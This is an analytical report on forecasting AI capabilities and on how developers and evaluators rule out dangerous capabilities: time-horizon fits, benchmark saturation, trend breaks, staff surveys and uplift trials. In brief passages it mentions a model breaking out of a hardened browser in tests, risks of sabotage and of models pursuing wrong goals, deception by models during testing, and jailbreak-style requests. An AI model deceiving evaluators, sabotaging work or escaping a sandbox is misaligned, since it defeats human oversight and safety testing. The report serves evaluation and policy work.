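The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of these lengths are about equally hard for an AI, so a small improvement can greatly lengthen a model's horizon. For example, if difficulty rises by 0.2 units between 3 and 30 minutes and by 2 units between 30 minutes and 5 hours, an improvement of 0.2 units could raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but would raise a 30-minute horizon only to about 38 minutes.

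To check that the new curves were better and not just more flexible, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both of their models were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the straight and curved versions are nearly the same, so the reanalysis changes the chart's earlier points more than its latest ones.

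Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each system an ability score that does not involve human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may be a good record of general ability on its tasks even where the label in minutes is misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's estimates.

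Another weakness in the data is that repeated runs of a system on the same task are not independent. If they were, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than single runs on six different tasks, and METR cannot make up for a shortage of long tasks by repeating the ones it has.

The researchers had no data on tasks longer than about 30 hours, and they see no reason to expect the roughly straight relationship between difficulty and time to continue beyond that point. Week-long tasks might be hardly more difficult for an AI than day-long ones, so that a small improvement would greatly increase its horizon, or they might be far more difficult. Testers can find out only by collecting results on such tasks and plotting difficulty against time again.

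The ECI has a related problem with its units. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty would leave its predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes, so the zero and the size of a unit are conventions, as they are in Celsius. Whether one gap is twice as large as another depends on the choice of S-curve, since a different curve could fit the scores equally well but stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The order of the models would stay the same, so a claim that one model is ahead of another is safer than a claim that progress has sped up.

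### One number for uneven skills

Suppose one model scores 90% on mathematics tests and 50% on programming tests, and another does the reverse. If the two kinds of test are equally difficult and have the same slope, both models get the same ECI. The score would not help a company choose between them as programming assistants, or help a regulator worried about one dangerous skill.

Epoch AI accepts that a single number is an oversimplification, but points out that it produces a plausible ranking of models. Ruan and colleagues provide independent support, having found that a few dimensions of capability explained nearly all the variation in benchmark scores. A single number still leaves out some differences between models, which may be small on average but large for the particular skill that someone cares about.

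Time horizons have the same limitation. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. In some fields, a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work by METR on video understanding, where how long a task took humans had little to do with whether an AI succeeded at it. A 50% horizon can still be calculated from such data, but it is little help in predicting which tasks the system can do.

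The unevenness also appears within one company's research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% that involve launching them, and 25% that involve writing code to run finished models.

### Clean tests and messy work

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects that the human times came from a small, unrepresentative group and that the tasks are artificial. METR itself had listed several ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A program must be able to score them, so they leave little room for judgment. They involve no other people or agents, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty.

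METR also says its human times are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because the people it hires start each task without any background, like new employees or freelancers. Agents did substantially worse when METR had people assess their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

Workplace data now give some idea of how far benchmark estimates exceed performance in real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own researchers' use of AI. He estimated the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

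Those longer estimates are converted from ECI scores, not measured directly by METR. The conversion uses a rule of thumb that five points on the published ECI, which has smaller units than the original version, correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon. An error in that rule would change the size of the gap, as would the difference between newcomers and experts, which Naam says could be as much as tenfold. Even a tenfold allowance would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times too long.

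The choice of an 80% success rate matters too. Between March and October 2026, according to OpenAI, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each pair of figures, with each range placed at its geometric middle, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
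| 50% horizon | About 51 minutes | About 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmarks' pace, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents had become much better at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, they agree with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

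Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. A workplace success rate reflects ordinary use, where instructions are often vague and the agent may lack information that everyone in the office knows. Peak capability assumes the most favourable conditions allowed, so a low success rate at work does not show that a benchmark has overstated it. To find out how much of the gap comes from vague instructions and missing information, a company could take a sample of tasks its agents failed, add the missing background and a clear standard of success, and run the same agents again.

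## Can saturation be forecast before the curve bends?

Forecasters can try to predict when the best models will come close to the top of a test, or the score at which they will stall. Forecasts of the date have sometimes been roughly right. Forecasting the score is much harder, because scores from before the curve bends fit almost any ceiling equally well.

### Why early scores fit almost any ceiling

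Suppose scores on a test could follow either of two logistic curves, both with a growth rate of 1 per year. One levels off at 60% with its midpoint at year 4, and the other at 100% with its midpoint at year 4.51.

| Year | Curve that levels off at 60% | Curve that levels off at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.08% | 1.09% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 16% | 18% |
| 4 | 30% | 38% |
| 6 | 53% | 82% |
| 8 | 59% | 97% |

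An analyst at year 2 has seen scores of about 1%, 3% and 7%, which fit both curves. On a 500-question test, the 95% margin of error for the latest score is about 2.3 points, while the curves are less than 0.4 points apart. Shrinking the margin to the size of that gap would take about 20,000 questions, and the analyst would still need to know the growth rate exactly to tell the curves apart.

The algebra shows why the two curves stay so close. Well before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator of the logistic formula hardly matters, and the formula reduces to

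score ≈ L e^(−rm) × e^(rx)

The ceiling L and the midpoint m appear only in the product L e^(−rm). Raising the ceiling from 60 to 100 leaves the product unchanged if the midpoint moves ln(100/60)/r, or 0.51 years, later. A ceiling of 80 with a midpoint at year 4.29 also gives the same product. Statisticians say that such data do not identify the ceiling.

By year 4 the curves are 7.5 points apart, which is more than the margin of error. But by then the first curve has reached its midpoint, so the evidence about the ceiling appears at about the same time as the bend.

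Knowing that the maximum score is 100% doesn't help, because the models may stall well below it. An analyst who sets L to 100 and fits the first curve's early scores will get a good fit but forecast about 80% for year 6, when the true figure will be 53%. Setting L to 100 assumes the level at which scores will plateau, so the fit can only estimate when they will approach it.

Whether a curve bends also depends on the scale. A percentage score has to flatten near 100% even if the models keep improving at the same pace. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises roughly linearly, with METR's time horizons, which rise exponentially, and argues that the two charts show essentially the same trend with a transformed vertical axis. A forecast that AI progress will level off therefore has to specify the measure.

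### Three ways to make the forecast

The simplest method is to fit an S-curve to the best scores on a single benchmark, taken at each date or at each amount of training compute, and extend it. If the best score was 20% in January 2025 and 40% a year later, a curve that levels off at 100% gives 64% for January 2027 and reaches 90% around September 2028.

A second method is a version of Ruan and colleagues' two-step fit, which predicts a model's general ability with a straight line and converts it into a test score with an S-curve. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared two measures of that ability in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. One was PC-1, the single number that accounts for the most variation in models' benchmark scores. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The two-step fit uses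 more data because the S-curve can include every model with a score, not only the record-holders.

PC-1 stops being a useful measure when all the benchmarks behind it saturate. Elo ratings do not saturate, but a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, and the pool will have changed by the forecast date.

Forecasters can also ask experts, who may know about a planned data centre or a promising research result that has not yet affected any score. Pimpale and colleagues report that in 2022 Jacob Steinhardt and others tried to forecast the best scores on the MATH benchmark and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and discussed factors such as the supply of training data and progress in algorithms.

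The wording of the question can make such a forecast unreliable. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked participants for the probability that, before 2029, some two-year period would bring as large a relative increase in effective compute (which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware) as the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR still saw signs that some participants had interpreted the concepts differently, so they may have been answering different questions.

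### Backtests, and a forecast that came due

In a backtest, a forecaster hides the later results, predicts them from the earlier ones and measures the error. David Owen did early work of this kind in 2024 on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. According to a summary by Pimpale and colleagues, he could predict the total score from training compute but not the scores on individual tasks. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel when the scores are combined, which makes the total easier to predict.

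Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square, which counts large misses more heavily) for record-setting models.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
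|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step methods, perhaps because it reflects improved algorithms as well as larger training runs. But few models set records, and some test periods lasted only two months, so more data could easily change the ranking.

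An error of eight points would be tolerable in a forecast of when a test will saturate, but it is far too large for estimating the ceiling. A year after the analyst in the example makes a forecast, the two curves are still only two points apart, so a method could do well in a short backtest whichever ceiling it assumed.

Pimpale and colleagues also published forecasts of future scores, using release date and Elo. They predicted that agents with the best available harnesses would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026. OpenAI reported a best score of 80.9% in February. The forecast was about six points too high, which is within the method's usual error.

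Flaws in the test may explain why the forecast was wrong. The researchers had assumed a ceiling of 100%, but the flaws OpenAI later found put the highest fair score at around 84%. Extrapolating past scores would not have revealed this limit. The researchers had also warned that their forecast might be too low because it did not account for the new reasoning models.

A second forecast, of 54%, was for agents using a simple harness with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Developers' published scores can't confirm or refute it because they come from better harnesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored about 33% with the simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one.

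The forecast dates had wide intervals. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. On RE-Bench, the set of AI research problems, they expected agents to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. These intervals assume the curve has the right shape and include only the uncertainty in the fit.

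### A plateau that did not arrive

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania published *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed on 6 June 2025. METR had fitted the same kind of curve to earlier data and put the inflection point far in the future.

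Ge and colleagues presented this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and accepted that the data alone could not rule out either. Their logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but this is weak evidence about the future because both figures come from the data used for fitting and the logistic curve has an extra parameter. The two fits also minimise different errors. METR's fit minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same at any length. The logistic fit minimises squared errors in the horizon itself, so a 10% miss on a 150-minute horizon counts 225, while a 50% miss on a 4-minute horizon counts only 4. The last few models therefore largely determine the logistic curve.

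A logistic curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, so doubling the value there gives a rough estimate of the plateau. METR originally estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. If the inflection point fell between those two models, the curve would level off somewhere between three and four and a half hours.

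Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, already had an estimated horizon of almost five hours on the same suite, but its interval was wide enough to be compatible with the plateau. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the plateau. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, thought the Opus 4.6 estimate seemed to invalidate a recent argument against exponential growth, even allowing for the noise in the estimate.

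The paper's second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats an AI model's horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. The first has its inflection in November 2024 and the second in June 2026, so the projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens only later. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. On this view, a steady exponential may be a series of separate advances, and it continues only if another arrives in time. They leave it to people who know the field to judge whether to expect one.

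Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among wrong predictions that a trend would flatten, because the next model released did not follow the paper's curve. Its other examples are solar power forecasts, which repeatedly predicted that new installations would level off, and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon fall more slowly. Growth must end eventually, but that is no reason to expect it to end at the time of the analysis.

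A list of failed plateau forecasts leaves out the correct ones, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail. The blog also describes a real plateau, in the airspeed record. The record rose through several generations of engine, each with its own S-curve, and stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody wanted to pay for the next generation. An engineer who understood the engines could have predicted this limit, but not from the chart alone.

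For a trend that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law, which expects a process to last about as long again as it has lasted already. In its simplest form, the probability that a trend of age T continues for at least another t years is

T / (T + t)

If rapid AI progress began in 2019, it is seven years old and has a 7/9 chance of lasting another two years, or a 22% chance of ending sooner. The weakness of this estimate is that it depends on the chosen start date. If the trend began with the first reasoning models, in September 2024, it is about two years old and has a 50% chance of ending within the next two.

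Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, also expects the doubling to stop. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he compares the extrapolations to predicting that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will keep doubling until college. He lists possible limits, including energy, chips and tasks whose results nobody can formally verify, but he doesn't say when time horizons will stop doubling or at what level, so no result could prove him wrong. He does make a testable forecast in the same essay, that Claude Mythos will score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs an AI can do.

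### A forecast revised after a month

People who extrapolate trends have also had to correct their forecasts. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast the longest time horizon any AI system would have at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. If it kept doubling slightly less than twice a year, as it had since 2019, it would reach just under 20 hours. Cotra allowed for some recent acceleration and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

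Cotra withdrew the forecast a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, after the estimate for Opus 4.6. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, which would require it to double roughly every three and a quarter months.

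According to November reports on METR's new suite, the best models could complete tasks of about a working week. If that means a 40-hour horizon, it is well above Cotra's first median and well below her revised guess. The comparison is loose, partly because the tasks have changed. Cotra had also doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure the horizon through the end of the year. Without such tasks, nobody could settle the forecast properly.

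Planned Obsolescence also gives a reason to expect a break in the trend. A one-hour debugging job has to be done by one person because each step depends on the last, but a project that would take one person several months can often be split among a team. An agent that can reliably do two-week tasks might manage much longer projects by dividing them up, and its horizon would then rise sharply without much improvement in ability. Cotra doubts this will fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

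### When the trend breaks

A trend break changes the trend itself, unlike most errors in a fit, which are small deviations from a stable trend. Earlier data contain no sign of the new trend. Reasoning models caused such a break in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability, starting from a small early sample, and judged each curve mainly by its error over the following six months. A pair of straight lines did best on three of the measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with scores rising two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for others.

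The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It comes from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also could not determine a growth rate for the other three, because several other accelerating curves fit the data almost as well.

The winning pair of lines relied on hindsight. For METR's data, the first test began in January 2024, eight months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, so nobody could then have drawn a separate line for reasoning models. None of the eight curves has an upper limit, so the tests could compare rates of growth but could not have favoured an S-curve with a ceiling.

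A second break became public on 5 November 2026, when METR reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

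Suppose the index had been rising by 10 points a year. A straight line fitted in October 2025 would have predicted another 10 points by October 2026, but the models would have gained 19. If the earlier scores had stayed within a point or two of the line, the forecast interval would have been a few points wide and would have excluded the result.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). That whole range is below METR's interval for the index.

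Outsiders also lacked the data behind METR's figure. It includes unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An earlier estimate, in the documentation for a model called Haiku 5.5, was about 1.7. Mowshowitz points out that from the public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had not otherwise changed.

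*AI is now building AI twice as fast*, by Rodriguez, describes a related objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for the jump, Ord puts the acceleration at only about 1.4 times. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos, also warned that the jump might be temporary.

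In the invented example, the 19-point gain could come from steady growth of 19 points a year, or from steady growth of 14 points plus a single jump of 5. Both explanations fit the past year's gain, but their forecasts for the next year differ by five points. As with the two ceilings, only later scores can show which is correct.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public report. Rodriguez cites a reply by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who argues that METR's conclusion rests mainly on the removed evidence, so Ord's objection affects only the published part. Shlegeris may be right, but outsiders can't check his claim without that evidence.

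Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that METR itself warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Progress in mathematics scores has not sped up much. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that Anthropic's index gives more weight to programming and agentic work, and that Epoch's depends more on mathematics among the strongest models. If so, the same models could show a sharp break on one index and a modest one on the other.

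METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times and it has little confidence in its current view. Looking for bottlenecks is still a better way to predict a plateau than curve-fitting, because someone who knows that a company will run out of chips or training data can predict a slowdown before it affects any score.

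### What a fair test of forecasts would look like

*Position*, a conference version of the Pennsylvania paper, calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Forecasters should publish their predictions before the results exist. Each question should specify the full test conditions and what happens if somebody corrects or withdraws the test. Without this last rule, a forecast for SWE-bench Verified could fail because of errors in the benchmark's answer key.

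The organisers should choose the tests in advance too, perhaps by taking every benchmark that developers reported in a given month. If they choose afterwards, they will tend to pick famous tests that models quickly mastered, and people who predicted plateaus will look worse than they should.

The methods compared need to include a curve with a ceiling fitted freely to the data, straight lines, accelerating curves, expert judgment and a forecast of no change. Every method should start from the same data. The test must also measure how well each method predicts the future. Nguyen and Fithian checked their versions of METR's curves on tasks they had held back, which is a sound way to compare estimates of a horizon. But their statistical model doesn't use release dates, so the check can't show how accurately anyone could forecast next year's horizon.

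Forecasters should give probabilities, and the organisers should grade them with a rule that rewards honest ones. One such rule is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 30% chance that a system's score would pass 80% by June gets 0.49 if it does and 0.09 if it doesn't. The rule also gives forecasters a reason to allow for trend breaks. A forecaster who sees a one-in-five chance that progress will double in speed can include that chance in the forecast, even without knowing what would cause it.

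A contest with only a few questions would prove little. A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the result only 60% of the time has about a one in six chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. Results on different benchmarks are also correlated, because one unexpectedly good model raises the scores on all of them. The contest would therefore have to cover many release periods as well as many tests.

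It should also score forecasts over several time horizons, such as six months, a year and four years, and report each score separately. The methods that are most accurate at six months may have no skill at predicting ceilings. In the two-curve example, forecasts made at year 2 that assume ceilings of 60% and 100% differ by only two points after one year, but by 29 after four.

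## What is used when no test can set an upper bound

AI developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can check a forecast of its peak capability. Their safety policies name capabilities that would require stronger protections, and for several years the companies used tests to argue that a new model lacked those capabilities. By 2026 the best models were passing those tests, and companies had to rely more on surveys, expert judgment and precautions.

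### How a rule-out test works

A rule-out test is easier than the capability it is meant to rule out. For example, a company may worry that a model could do a junior researcher's whole job. Anyone who could do that job could also speed up a piece of code in an afternoon, so a model that can't speed up the code even after thorough elicitation can't do the job. A model that passes may still be far from able to do the job, so the test is useful only while models fail it.

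Most of these tests could no longer set an upper bound on Claude Opus 4.6's capability when Anthropic released it in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report published with the model, compares it with a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model crosses this threshold if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have to identify the main risks from a model that pursues the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them.

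In one test, the model had to make low-level code run faster. Anthropic had set the limit at a 100-fold speed-up, and estimated that an expert would need about eight hours for a 200-fold speed-up and 40 hours for a 300-fold one. Opus 4.6 achieved at best a 190-fold speed-up with the standard harness, equivalent to just under eight hours of expert work by that estimate. Changing only the harness, to an experimental one, raised its best result to 427-fold, equivalent to more than 40 hours.

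Opus 4.6 also passed the limits on all six computational biology tasks in one set, and solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, with 30 attempts at each problem. However, when people used the model to write virology protocols in one trial, their work contained 6.6 critical errors on average. Anthropic regards an average above 1.8 as evidence that a model is below its threshold for biological weapons.

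Opus 4.6 also narrowly failed a test for a lower threshold, solving an average of 21.24 of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified when the pass mark was half. Anthropic had chosen problems it considered valid, but some may have been among those that OpenAI's auditors later found faulty. If three of the 45 were impossible, the model solved more than half of the rest. The result made little practical difference because Anthropic already had the protections for that threshold.

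### The survey of 16 staff

Most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey. It asked 16 technical staff whether better tools and harnesses could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their view, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as none out of 16.

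METR reviewed this evidence with access to some unpublished documents. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered that the model was below the threshold. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same result as sixteen who put it at one in a thousand.

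The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities the company did not expect to see. Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied a higher risk, though METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on them.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible report of the model automating any dangerous field. It also thought Anthropic's threshold missed part of the danger, because progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction.

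Anthropic called its position a "gray zone". It prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused any internal work on the model where that work did not yet meet stricter security rules.

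On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the test material had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. In separate expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. These successes allowed OpenAI to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion in only 25 days.

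After the designation, the case for releasing Astra had to rest on its safeguards. OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring and limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. The problem of the upper bound returns with these protections, because testers have to estimate how often the best attackers could get past them.

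### The cost of harder tests

The obvious response to a saturated test is to write a harder one. For a test of time horizons, a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity in April 2026 estimated that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the work of designing the tasks.

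Tests require more human work as models improve, because harder tasks take people longer. If time horizons grow tenfold in a year, as reports on METR's newer suite suggest, the next set of 50 tasks would need about 32,000 hours of human work. Writing and checking tasks also takes time, so models may saturate a new test before it is ready. The staff member thought it likely that by mid-2027, if progress continued at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models.

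Better tests could delay this but not prevent it. If models keep improving, they will eventually have some of the capabilities the tests were meant to rule out, and an accurate test will show this.

### What the substitutes can bound

| Method | What it can bound | Time needed | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Later gains from elicitation, if past gains are a good guide | Little beyond the original test | Whoever sets the margin |
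| Uplift trial | How much a model helps people like the participants | Months | The researchers, and whoever approves publication |
| Staff survey | Nothing firmly; it records opinions | Short | The company and its employees |
| Expert forecast | Nothing directly; it gives a probability | Short | The forecasters, and whoever informs them |
| Unsolved problems | A minimum capability | Days per attempt, plus checking | Whoever chooses the problems and checks the answers |
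| Open-world trial | What people have achieved with the model so far | Weeks to months | Whoever records and reports the results |
| Outside evaluation | Depends on the evidence the evaluators see or collect | About seven weeks for METR's review | The evaluators, and the company that gives them access |

A safety margin means acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a company would consider a model dangerous at 60% on some test, and better prompts and harnesses have added up to 25 points to earlier models' scores after release. It could introduce protections at 35%. The right size for the margin is hard to choose. In the code-speed test, a twofold margin would have been too small, because the experimental harness more than doubled the best result. A margin also can't help once a model scores near the top of the test.

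The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to elicit a model's capabilities thoroughly and to allow a margin. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they must use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and of deception by the model during testing. Examples include changing the compute available at test time, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. The elicitation must at least match the abilities of the relevant attackers and the way people are expected to use the model, including similar tools.

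The Code of Practice requires a strong search for a model's peak capability, but not proof that the search found the maximum. A separate measure requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, but does not specify its size. The code is voluntary, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which the Commission could enforce from August 2026.

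Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people do something, and they can put an upper limit on that help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial so far in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked by themselves on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

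Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial gives a rough upper limit of 2.6 times.

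That limit applies only to these novices, who had four hours of training in using language models, and to models from mid-2025. The researchers caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Such trials also take time. The laboratory work for this one ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

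Anthropic's virology trial was much shorter. Participants had three days to write protocols, which they did not carry out. The groups that tested earlier models had two or four days, which makes it harder to compare the models.

Staff surveys are faster still, and staff know things about a model that outsiders don't. METR recommends asking more people, wording the questions neutrally, and including an answer such as "less than 1%". Those changes would make the answers more informative, but METR doubts that people can judge how AI affects their own work or how much better a model they have barely used could become.

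Expert forecasts can draw on more kinds of evidence, but their record is mixed. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with language models to complete the core tasks. They overestimated both rates, and the trial did not find the more than twofold increase they expected from models. Such overestimates would lead to unnecessary caution, but one trial can't show that forecasters usually overestimate.

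Testing models on unsolved problems avoids the cost of human baselines, and no solutions can have leaked. Once a problem is solved, later models may have learned the answer, so testers should try each batch on several models at the same time. Like other tests, unsolved problems are better for revealing capabilities than for ruling them out.

In an open-world trial, people give the model real work, such as a pilot project that a company needed to do anyway, and watch what happens. Public release provides similar evidence on a much larger scale, and METR used such evidence in judging Opus 4.6. But this evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release, and people who misuse a model have good reason not to report their success.

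Outside evaluators can check whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion. METR began its official review on 6 March 2026 and delivered the final versions on 27 April, more than two months after the model's release. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information. The European Commission's code generally limits publication delays to 30 business days for independent evaluators who study a model after release.

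Under the code, a company should also have outsiders evaluate a model before release unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Outside evaluators can reduce the need to trust the company, but they can't supply an upper bound.

### Judgment or measurement

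Critics object that these substitutes replace measurement with opinion. In his commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's formal tests no longer reveal much and that the company relies on "vibes". He agrees with the decision to release the model but thinks the process is breaking down and might not lead to the right decision for a later model. Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that evaluations should not be the main way to ensure that AI systems are safe.

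One reply is that a decision doesn't require an exact maximum. Suppose a company will release a model only if the chance that it has a certain dangerous capability is below 5%. If evaluators estimate the chance at 1%, and at most 3% after allowing for what they might have missed, the company has enough information to decide. Anthropic's survey could not have supported such a decision, because its lowest answer covered every probability up to 50%. The European code accepts both probability distributions and qualitative ratings such as "moderate" or "critical".

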